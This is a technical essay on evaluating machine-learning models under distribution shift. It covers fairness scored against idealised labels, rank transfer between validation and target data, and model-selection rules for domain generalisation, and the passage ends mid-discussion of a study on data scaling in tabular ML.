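*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses a dataset of 856 pupils, each labelled with a person's guess about how the pupil would do at school and with the actual outcome. It trains neural networks on the guesses, applies fairness methods at different strengths, and scores the networks against both labels, averaging the results over five random splits.

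Fairer networks were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual outcomes. The ranking of methods also reversed, with the methods that had the best trade-off on the guesses doing worse on the outcomes. A developer with only the guesses would therefore have chosen one of the weaker methods.

Defrance and colleagues show this reversal in a plot, without exact figures for the gains. The dataset is also small. If a fifth of the pupils were in each test set, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The outcomes are less biased than the guesses, but they may still be biased because teachers and schools may also treat pupils unequally. Still, nobody constructed the outcomes to make fair models look good, so the fairness methods could have done worse.

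### Evidence from a simulated ideal world

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) simulated credit applications in two worlds. A protected attribute such as gender affected applicants' finances and their risk of not repaying in the "real" world, but had no direct or indirect effect in the ideal world. In each of 25 runs, they trained models on data from the "real" world with an increasingly strong penalty for treating the groups differently. As the penalty grew, AUROC fell on test data from the "real" world and rose on test data from the ideal world.

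In practice nobody can collect data from the ideal world, so Leininger and colleagues tried two ways of approximating it. Both rely on a diagram of which variables affect which others. One method, called warping, moves each member of the disadvantaged group to the same rank in the other group's distribution. For example, an applicant with the median debt in the first group gets the median debt of the second. The researchers then trained and tested ordinary models within each version of the data:

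| Data for training and testing | Gap between groups, simulation | AUROC, simulation | Gap between groups, mortgages | AUROC, mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 17.5 points | 0.887 | 19.1 points | 0.716 |
| Ideal | 1.3 points | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| First approximation (fairadapt) | 1.8 points | 0.886 | 1.1 points | 0.712 |
| Second approximation (warping) | 1.8 points | 0.893 | 0.6 points | 0.713 |

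The mortgage data covers 83,808 applications in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants.

The simulation shows that the approximations can come close to a known ideal world when the diagram is right. The mortgage results are weaker evidence because there was no independent ideal data to check against. Each approximation removed the gap from its own test data, so the small gaps there mainly show that it worked as designed. The similar AUROCs don't show that the change preserved predictive performance, because each measures agreement with a different set of labels.

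### The circularity objection

If an evaluator defines the ideal world so that fairness holds in it, a fair model scores well there partly because of that definition. In the credit simulation, the protected attribute has no effect in the ideal world, and the penalty pushes models to predict no effect. Blum and Stangl's proof has a similar feature. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) call a distribution ideal if its most accurate classifier is exactly fair, however one weighs the different kinds of error. They point out that Blum and Stangl's unbiased distribution meets this definition by construction.

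An invented example shows how much depends on the evaluator. The records list 70 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in another as qualified. Model R approves exactly those people, and Model F approves 20 more from the second group. An evaluator who believes that both groups are equally qualified changes 20 labels in the second group to "qualified":

| Labels that the evaluator changes | Model R | Model F |
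|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| The 20 people whom F also approves | 90% | 100% |
| 20 people at random from the 50 listed as unqualified | 90% | 88% on average |

All of these labels except the original records give the two groups equal rates, but F scores best only if the evaluator changes the right people's labels. As Favier and colleagues warn in the health-care case, changing the wrong people's labels can move the data even further from the fair world.

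It is often impossible to tell from the data which ideal world is right. In one of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, 56% of men and 44% of women have the favourable label. They show that label bias could have produced this data from a world where men and women have the same true rate, and that this rate could be anything from 33% to 67%.

The objection is weaker against tests of whether a method can recover a known answer. In the experiment with 110 biased training sets, many methods designed for fairness did badly. Such a test can find faults in a method, but it can't show that the real world resembles the simulated one.

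### How to answer the objection

The best solution is to collect correct labels independently, as with the pupils' actual outcomes. When there are only two possible labels, the developer can compare two models by labelling just a sample of the cases where they disagree, because the models' scores differ only on those cases and exactly one model is right about each. If R and F disagree on 2,000 people, the developer can take a random 100 of them and find out which are qualified. If F is right about 65, it is very probably the better model, because 65 is three standard errors above an even split.

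The people who check the labels shouldn't know what either model predicted, and preferably shouldn't know each person's group. To estimate each model's accuracy, they also need to check a random sample of all cases, including those where both models agree with the records. But sometimes nobody can obtain a correct label. For example, an applicant who never got a loan has no repayment record. In other cases, competent judges disagree about what the label should be, such as whether a language model's false statement is a lie.

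Without independent labels, the evaluator can state the assumptions behind the ideal world and check them against the data. Another of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets lists these people as qualified:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

We assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's sex and true label, and we treat these small samples as exact. All the men with doctorates have the favourable label and none with bachelor's degrees do, so the men's labels can't contain random errors, and their true rate must be 45/63, or 71%. By similar reasoning, the women's true rate is at most 41%. Label bias of this kind therefore can't have produced this data from equal true rates. But the data fits a world in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely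 to be qualified, and a third of the qualified women have the wrong label.

The evaluator can also calculate how wrong the records would have to be to change the decision. Model F beats Model R if more than 10 of the 20 people they disagree about are qualified. Someone who knows how the records were made may be able to judge whether that is likely, even without knowing the exact number.

Reporting scores against both the recorded and the idealised labels also helps. If F scores 90% on the recorded labels and 100% on the idealised ones, readers can see that it departs from a tenth of the existing decisions and that its advantage depends on the new labels for those cases. They would miss this if they saw only the idealised score, and with only the recorded score they would take every correction for a mistake.

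### Measurement errors and claims about how the world ought to be

Idealised data may correct a false record or describe a world that its designers consider fairer than the real one. A doctor can check a cost-based label against a patient's actual health needs. The mortgage data is harder to correct. A lender may have refused a Black applicant who would have repaid, which makes the refusal a poor label for creditworthiness. Another applicant may have high debts because past discrimination reduced their family's income. The record of those debts is accurate, although the situation it describes may be unjust.

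Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, so their methods change applicants' debts as well as the lenders' decisions. They note that other researchers would leave some of these effects in place. The choice may have good moral or legal grounds, but examining the applicants could not show that it is correct.

| | Correcting a measurement | Describing a fairer world |
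|---|---|---|
| Example | Replacing costs with a doctor's assessment of need | Removing every effect of race from mortgage data |
| What the evaluator changes | Usually only the labels | The labels and often the features |
| What could show that the change is wrong | Better evidence about the same people | A moral or legal argument |
| What a good score predicts | Correct answers about real people | Correct answers if the world were as described |

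A bank that wants to know how many borrowers will repay needs their actual debts and, where possible, actual repayments. A score from the fairer world can't measure this, but it may still help a bank or regulator judge how closely the model's decisions match those it would make if race had no effect on applicants' finances.

When a dataset needs both measurement corrections and moral adjustments, the evaluator should make the corrections first and record each model's score, then make the adjustments and score the models again. People who reject the moral assumptions can still use the first set of scores.

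## Checking whether ordinary validation already ranks the models correctly

New test cases and corrected labels are expensive, but a developer who only has to choose between models may not need many of them. If every model loses 20 points of accuracy on the target distribution, the model that scored best on a random held-out sample is still the best choice, though it may not be good enough to use. So it is worth checking whether the models keep their order on a small target sample before building a large evaluation set.

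### Rank transfer

Rank transfer is how far the order of the models on the validation set matches their order on the target distribution. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measure it as the Spearman correlation between the models' validation losses and their target losses. This correlation uses only the ranks, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. For n models without ties, it is

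$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Here are five invented models and two possible targets, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Validation | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 70 | 89 |
| Model 2 | 94 | 68 | 89.5 |
| Model 3 | 93 | 65 | 90 |
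| Model 4 | 92 | 63 | 90.5 |
| Model 5 | 91 | 60 | 91 |
| Average | 93 | 65.2 | 90 |

On the first target, average accuracy falls by almost 28 points but the models stay in the same order, so rank transfer is 1. On the second, it falls by only 3 points but the order reverses. The ranks differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the squared differences add up to 40 and rank transfer is 1 − 240/120 = −1. A developer who trusts validation picks Model 1 both times, which is the best choice on the first target and the worst on the second.

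*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the difference in target loss between the chosen model and the best one available. Here regret is zero on the first target and only 2 points on the second, because the models perform so similarly there. High rank transfer doesn't guarantee low regret either. If only the top two of five models swap places, rank transfer is still 0.9, but regret could be 1 point or 15. A developer therefore needs to check both rank transfer and regret.

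Public leaderboards raise the same issue, since people use them to choose models for their own tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging leaderboards for language-model agents by how well systems' ranks on the benchmark correlate with their ranks outside it.

### Evidence that the order survives

The best-known evidence in favour of ordinary validation comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, after converting both with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a rising straight line:

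| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) | A new version, collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new version, collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
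| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. If every point lay exactly on a rising line, rank transfer would be 1, however large the drop. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

These figures overstate how well ordinary validation ranks models of similar quality, because the pools contained both very weak and very strong models. Validation can be excellent at rejecting bad models and still be a poor guide for choosing among good ones. Suppose the target accuracies predicted by the line have a standard deviation of 10 points across the pool, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then R² is 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99. On a shortlist of good models whose predicted accuracies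 have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same scatter gives an R² of 0.5.

In the wildlife results, pretrained models and models trained from scratch followed different lines, so a model of each kind with the same validation score could be expected to score differently on new cameras. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, there was no useful line. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation.

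### How the order can reverse

An inverse relation can arise when a pattern helps on the training distribution and misleads on the target. Suppose the shape of an animal gives the right answer for 85% of photos everywhere, while the background gives the right answer for 95% of the training photos but only 30% of the target photos. If a model follows the background on a share s of photos, chosen at random, and the shape on the rest, its accuracies in per cent are

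$$\text{validation} = 85 + 10s \qquad \text{target} = 85 - 55s$$

A model that ignores the background scores 85% on both validation and the target. One that uses only the background scores 95% on validation and 30% on the target, so the target score falls by 5.5 points for every point gained on validation.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern on Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Versions of the same network that scored higher on the training hospitals tended to score lower on the new hospital. The differences in validation accuracy were small, so the researchers also used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. The resulting models varied more widely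 and showed a much clearer inverse trend, although among the weaker models the two scores rose together.

Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with standard training methods and found inverse relations, to different extents, on four. The finding therefore extends beyond the second way of training, which few developers may use. On Waterbirds, where the background often gives away the type of bird, the point in training with the best validation score was usually not the one with the best score on shifted data.

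They also explain how earlier studies could have missed this. When they put all ten pretrained networks on one graph and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the inverse trend disappeared. What remained was a vertical band of models with similar validation scores and very different scores on the new hospital. They list five patterns that such a graph can show, four of them from an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues:

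| Target accuracy as validation accuracy rises | Likely reason | Use of validation for choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | The shift is mild | Good |
| Varies widely among models with similar validation scores | Several patterns fit the training data, but only some work on the target | Little |
| Stays low for every model | The shift is too severe for anything to carry over | None, and no model is worth choosing |
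| No clear trend | As in the second row, but training also produces some weak models | Little |
| Falls | Models gain on validation from patterns that mislead on the target | Harmful |

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation negative, and proves a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Roughly, a model can fit every wrong label only by using something other than the real signal, such as irrelevant features. If those features behave differently on the target, the adjustments that fitted the wrong labels cause mistakes on ordinary cases. So a developer who knows that many training labels are wrong has reason to doubt the validation order, even if the inputs look representative.

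### Whether the benchmarks chose easy shifts

On most leading benchmarks, models' accuracy on shifted data rises closely with their accuracy on ordinary validation data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these benchmarks lack the kinds of shift that developers worry about. Researchers use them to test whether models rely on spurious correlations, which predict the label in the training data but are not part of the task. Yet ordinary training, which does nothing to discourage this reliance, often gets the best score on shifted data. The paper derives conditions that a shift must meet to reveal the reliance, and under those conditions the pattern should not appear. Since it does appear on most leading benchmarks, the paper concludes that relying on spurious correlations does little harm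 under their shifts. A later version recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break these correlations.

This argument limits what the results from Miller and colleagues can show, but a benchmark that is a bad test of spurious correlations can still resemble the shift that a particular developer faces. The rising line offers some reassurance to a company whose satellite images will simply be a few years newer, but not to the startup that used students as healthy controls, because its target data lacks the age difference that its classifier could exploit.

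Even when shifted accuracy rises with validation accuracy overall, it can fall as validation accuracy rises within a particular group of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method that searches shifted test sets for such groups, and some of the groups it found made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will nearly always find a few examples that better models get wrong, so the size of the groups is more convincing than their existence. They also report that the examples in a group had something meaningful in common. If errors on one group of people would be especially serious, the developer should calculate rank transfer for that group separately.

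### Molecules, proteins and drugs

The study by Nagarsekar and colleagues is useful because it measures rank transfer directly, on realistic shifts, among models that a developer might actually compare. For each task they trained 48 small neural networks with different learning rates, widths, depths and amounts of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They repeated this 20 or 30 times with a new set of 48 each time. These were the average results:

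| Task | Target data | Rank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties of molecules, in five versions | A random sample, or molecules with new core structures | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to drugs | Drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | Variants with mutations at different positions | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic Core, a set of protein variants | Variants that work better than any in training | −0.10 |

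In one of the molecular versions, the validation molecules shared core structures with the training molecules, while the target molecules did not. The researchers designed this version to make validation fail, but rank transfer was 0.72. In another experiment, they gradually moved the target further from the training data. For one molecular property, the error of the model chosen by validation more than doubled, from 0.35 to 0.83, but rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40.

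They also tried to disrupt rank transfer on the drug task by moving the cases that every network found difficult into the target data. Rank transfer rose instead, from an average of 0.19 to 0.83 and 0.71 in two repeats. The hard cases lowered every network's score by a similar amount, and the easier validation cases gave less noisy scores. Because the researchers used the networks' own errors to make this split, the result isn't evidence about real drugs, but it does show that a target can be harder without favouring different models.

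Different models did best on Hydrophobic Core, where the networks trained on poorly functioning variants and had to extrapolate to predict the quality of better ones. Compared with the network selected by validation, the one that extrapolated best typically had about twice the learning rate, four times the width and less regularisation. A validation sample from the training range could not have tested extrapolation, however large it was.

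The amylase result is harder to interpret. About a quarter of the networks had collapsed and gave every variant the same score, and most of the others were largely inactive. Excluding both groups typically left only 11 of the 48 networks. The rank transfer of 0.01 comes from these smaller pools, and the researchers chose the filter after seeing the first results. With all 48 networks included, rank transfer was −0.75. The collapsed networks did badly on validation but well on the target, where always predicting the training average gave a lower error than most networks whose predictions varied.

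### Choosing by the shape of the network instead

If validation can't rank the models, some property of the trained networks might. A popular candidate is curvature, which measures how quickly the training loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. Researchers have long linked low curvature, or a "flat" solution, to good performance on new data. Nagarsekar and colleagues expected curvature to become more useful as rank transfer fell. They measured curvature in the steepest direction, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They also tested a measure that takes less compute, based on how strongly the network's units respond to the training data.

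Neither solved the problem. On Hydrophobic Core, the median squared errors were:

| How to choose from the pool | Error on the target |
|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 22.9 |
| Lowest curvature | 25.3 |
| Lowest value of the cheaper measure | 22.8 |
| Fewest parameters | 22.1 |
| At random | 23.0 |
| Best network in the pool | 20.6 |

Choosing by curvature was clearly worse than choosing at random. Combining validation with the measure that needs less compute also led to worse choices than validation alone. Picking the smallest network worked better than validation because the smallest networks happened to have more suitable learning rates and regularisation. The best networks were wider, so small networks did not extrapolate better because of their size.

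On Amylase, the measure that takes less compute beat validation in all 20 repeats, but it did so by choosing networks in which typically 99.8% of the units never activated. Such a network has very low activity and a low average error, but is useless for finding a better enzyme. Anyone who selects models by a measure that rewards low activity or low curvature should first check that the chosen model's predictions vary.

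The measure that is easier to obtain tracked the gap between training and target loss on most tasks. But target loss is the training loss plus the gap, so tracking the gap isn't enough to rank the models. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has a lower target loss than one with a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. These results come from small networks with fixed descriptions of each molecule or protein, so they may not apply to large pretrained models.

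### Medical images

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, and tested them on images from other sources. They chose every setting by its validation score. In five of six searches, they found afterwards that another setting would have done better on at least one outside test set.

The count of five in six makes validation look worse than it was. The scores are Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. In one search over four learning rates for polyps, validation's choice scored 0.009 below the best on one outside set. Averaged over the three outside sets, it was the best of the four, with 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up. In a search on skin images, the average shortfall was 0.002. Repeating a run with identical settings could change a score by up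 to 0.013, so these shortfalls can't be distinguished from chance. The count is also a strict test. If validation had a 70% chance of picking the best setting for each of three outside sets, it would miss at least one of them 66% of the time.

The mistakes were larger between different kinds of model. Kutlusan and Li compared two U-Nets, a standard design for outlining medical images, with an adapted version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million ordinary photos. The results for breast ultrasound were:

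| Test images | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.803 |
| First outside source (BrEaST) | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Second outside source (BUS-UCLM) | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.705 |

Choosing by validation score would have selected the residual U-Net, which was the worst of the three on both outside sources, scoring 0.067 and 0.107 below DINOv2. Its validation lead is weak evidence because it rests on only 54 images. But DINOv2 also scored higher than both U-Nets on all the outside polyp and skin sets, even though on polyps it was level with the plain U-Net on images from the training sources. As with the wildlife photos, pretraining changed how well a model with a given validation score did on new data. Validation was good enough for choosing a learning rate but a poor guide to whether to use a pretrained model.

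Ordinary validation may rank models correctly for one outside dataset but not for another. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) trained 11 pretrained networks to classify images from swallowed camera capsules, using data from a Norwegian hospital. The networks' ranking on that data agreed substantially with their ranking on German images, but only weakly with their ranking on images from a hospital in Delhi. The German and Delhi rankings also agreed only weakly with each other. The network that ranked first on the Norwegian data also ranked first on one of the outside sets, but in the middle on the other. The Norwegian and German rankings may have agreed more because some of the German images came from the same type of capsule as the training images, but the datasets differed in too many ways to be sure. A developer choosing a network for use in Delhi would need some images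 from Delhi to compare the candidates.

### Measuring rank transfer on a small target sample

A developer can measure rank transfer as follows:

1. Put together a varied pool of models. Include different designs, pretrained and untrained starting points, random seeds and lengths of training. If possible, include a model trained to ignore the known fault. A pool of near-identical models can hide an inverse relation.
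2. Remove models that give nearly the same answer to everything, and record how many there were.
3. Draw a random sample of target cases and label them by the target's standard. Score every model on the same cases.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between validation and target scores, first for the whole pool, then for each kind of model and for the models that might realistically be chosen.
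5. Calculate the regret, meaning how far validation's choice falls below the best model on the target sample.
6. Draw a random sample of the same size from the validation data, and correlate the models' scores on it with their scores on the remaining validation data. This gives a reference value for rank transfer without any shift.

The reference value matters because a small sample makes rank transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose the models' true target accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and for any two models exactly one is right on 10% of cases. Even if the order carried over perfectly, the correlation would average about 0.8 with 100 target cases and about 0.94 with 400. So a result of 0.75 is concerning if the reference is 0.98, but not if it is 0.8.

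The number of models also limits precision. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

If the correlation is 0.5, this gives a range of 0.24 to 0.69 for 48 models and −0.16 to 0.85 for 11. The formula treats the models as independent, but copies that differ only in their random seed add less information than independent models would. To see how much the result depends on the particular target cases, the developer can resample those cases with replacement a thousand times and recalculate the correlation and regret each time. Regret will tend to look too high because the best score on a small sample is partly luck.

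If the regret is still unclear, the next labels should go to cases that help separate the leading models. Kay and colleagues automate this with a method that keeps a running estimate of the probability that each model is the best, and selects the case whose label should reduce the uncertainty most. In more than half of their 26 tests, it found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and in more than 80% it needed fewer than 100. However, its initial estimates come from what most of the models agree on, so they could be misleading at first if all the models learned the same fault from the same training data. The labelled cases are also no longer a random sample, so the developer shouldn't use them to calculate rank transfer.

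If nobody can label even a few target cases, the developer can check whether the models keep the same order on the most similar data available, such as data from a hospital left out of training. If the order changes under a shift milder than the expected one, that is a strong warning, but an unchanged order is much weaker evidence, as *Beyond Static Leaderboards* notes about its own mildest test.

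The decision then depends on the results:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Rank transfer is close to the reference and regret is small | Choose by ordinary validation |
| Rank transfer is good within each kind of model but poor between kinds | Choose settings by ordinary validation, and choose the kind of model on target data |
| Rank transfer is well below the reference and regret is large | Choose on out-of-distribution data |
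| Rank transfer is low but regret is small | Choose by cost, speed or performance on the most important group |
| The intervals are too wide to tell | Label more target cases |

Choosing a model on out-of-distribution data also requires a rule for which data and which score to use. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes any method for generalising to new domains as incomplete without such a rule. The developer should repeat the check when adding a new kind of model, because a result from 40 U-Nets is weak evidence of how the first pretrained model will compare with them.

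## Choosing a rule for selecting models

If ordinary validation ranks the models badly, the developer needs another way to choose between them, often without labelled data from the target. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in domain generalisation, where a model trains on several domains, such as tissue images from three hospitals, and has to do well on a domain it has never seen. Domain generalisation is harder than domain adaptation, where the developer has at least some unlabelled inputs from the target.

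### How selection became part of the learning problem

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a decade of domain generalisation research and found that researchers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Some researchers didn't explain how they had chosen these settings, so readers couldn't rule out that the test data had influenced the choice. A new training method could also look better than an old one just because its inventors had tuned it differently.

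In ordinary supervised learning, developers can choose settings using validation data from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data, so any way of choosing relies on an assumption about how the unseen domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the learning problem. For example, many methods add a penalty that discourages the model from relying on patterns that differ between domains. Such a method is the same as plain training if the penalty is zero, but a very large penalty may make the model ignore useful information too. A description of the method therefore has to include how to set the penalty before anyone can know which model it will produce.

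"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to select models. It also recommends that researchers who choose settings using the test domain say so and limit how often they look at it.

### DomainBed's three rules

DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with this study, includes three selection rules. Suppose a developer has data from hospitals 1, 2 and 3 and wants a model for hospital 4.

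Pooled validation applies ordinary held-out validation to several domains. The developer sets aside a random 20% of each hospital's data, trains on the rest, and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the combined held-out data. This assumes that images from hospital 4 will resemble the mixture from the other three.

With leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains three models for each setting, each without one of the hospitals, and scores each model on the hospital it missed. If A_e(c) is the accuracy of setting c on the missing hospital e, and there are m hospitals, the setting's score is

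$$\bar{A}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} A_e(c)$$

The developer then trains a final model with the best setting on data from all three hospitals. This method assumes that hospital 4 comes from the same wider population of hospitals as the others, and that the goal is good average performance across that population. It also takes more training, since trying 20 settings requires 60 models instead of 20, plus the final one.

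Oracle selection uses labelled data from hospital 4. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, because the problem assumes that no such data exists, but it gives an idea of how much better selection could help. They evaluated each of 20 settings on the target data only once, at the end of training. An oracle score can therefore be too high, because it uses target data, or too low, because of this limit.

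The rules can lead to three different choices. Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for three sizes of penalty:

| Penalty | Pooled validation | Hospital 1 left out | Hospital 2 left out | Hospital 3 left out | Average when left out | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94 | 82 | 70 | 79 | 77 | 72 |
| Medium | 92 | 81 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 78 |
| Large | 88 | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79 | 83 |

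Pooled validation picks the small penalty, which does worst at hospital 4. Leaving out one hospital at a time picks the medium one, which is 6 points better there. The large penalty is better still, but only data from hospital 4 would show that.

### What the first DomainBed study found

The 2020 study compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. For each method and target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine methods was plain training, which minimises the average error and ignores which domain each example came from. Another was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. These were their accuracies, in per cent:

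| | Pooled validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, average of seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM, average of seven datasets | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Plain training, Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

The paper that introduced IRM demonstrated it on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits. The colour helps to predict the label, but the relation changes between domains, so a model that relies on colour can fail on a new one. With pooled validation, IRM scored 51.8%, about the same as plain training. With oracle selection it scored 70.2%, almost 12 points ahead of plain training under the same rule. The 20 settings included good ones, but pooled validation didn't find them. The choice of selection rule could therefore determine whether a researcher reported great success for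 IRM on this dataset or no benefit.

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. The choice of rule made a larger difference, since oracle selection raised plain training's average by about two points and IRM's by about three.

The results make leave-one-domain-out validation look worse than it usually was, because almost 80% of its 3.2-point deficit against pooled validation comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, plain training averages 69.5% with pooled validation and 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out validation. The method probably collapses on Colored MNIST because the relation between colour and label has one direction in two of the three domains and the opposite direction in the third. When the target is one of the two matching domains, the two training domains have opposite relations, so the developer trains on one colour pattern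 and validates on its reverse. The settings that learn the least can then get the best scores.

### What has changed since

In the version they published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 methods and trained 58,000 models. Pooled validation still did better than leaving out one domain at a time, and oracle selection improved plain training by 2.3 points. They also tried limiting the size of the oracle's validation set instead of the number of times they could check it, but the results varied too much to be useful. Choosing among many settings with a handful of target examples may therefore be unreliable.

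Researchers still don't agree on one rule. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses pooled validation, while *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses the test domain. Scores from papers that use different rules aren't directly comparable, because the rule alone can change a score by more than the usual difference between methods.

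More recent work also finds that better selection could help. In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained 88,320 networks to recognise people's activities from body sensors. Oracle selection scored nearly two points higher than pooled validation, although the 16 methods ranked in largely the same order. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) examines the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Choosing checkpoints by validation on the training domains captured only about 53% of the best checkpoints' gain over plain training in one kind of shift, and about 26% in the other. One network scored 1.0 point below plain training when its checkpoint was chosen this way, but 2.8 points above it with its best checkpoint. Both studies probably overstate what a rule could achieve in practice, because they report the best result on the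 same test data they used to pick it, and some of that result is luck.

As with SCAN, pretraining makes it harder to know whether a held-out domain is really unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns of this for networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos, and *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) does so for models trained on huge web datasets. Private records that were never online make a better held-out domain.

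### A stricter test of leaving domains out

A researcher who tries ten selection rules on a benchmark and reports the best one has used the benchmark's test data, even if each rule uses only training domains. To avoid this, Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image benchmarks, fixed it, and then tested it on two others. The rule works as follows:

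1. Score 64 settings by pooled validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, measure accuracy on every training domain when it is left out.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation between domains:

$$R(c) = \bar{A}(c) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(A_e(c)-\bar{A}(c)\right)^2}$$

In the hospital example, the small penalty scores 77 − 5.1 = 71.9 and the medium one scores 81 − 0.8 = 80.2. The subtraction lowers the scores of settings that do well on some hospitals and badly on others.

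The two new benchmarks contained photos of wild animals from four locations and images of car interiors from ten car models, for a total of 14 target domains. With the benchmarks weighted equally, the rule improved accuracy by 0.097 percentage points over pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. It gained 2.7 points at one wildlife location but lost 4.3 on one car model.

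The rule did what Zaveri designed it to do on the training domains, where every setting it chose had a better leave-one-domain-out score than pooled validation's choice. But that improvement didn't carry over reliably to new domains. The interval includes both a useful gain and a real loss, so we can't conclude that the two rules are equally good. Still, the new rule would have to perform better to be worth the extra training. With nine car models to train on, measuring the 16 finalists means training 144 more networks, before any repeats.

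### When more training data makes selection harder

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) found in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* that adding training data can make the choice of rule more important, although developers often hope that enough data will make it unimportant. They used eight tabular datasets and increased the training data from 10,000 rows to as many as about ten million, while keeping the test data the same. In seven of the eight, the test data came from a later period than the training data. For example, they trained on flight delays from 2016–2022 and tested on those from 2024. They compared two ways of choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, using either random rows from the training period or rows from a period between training and test, such as 2023.

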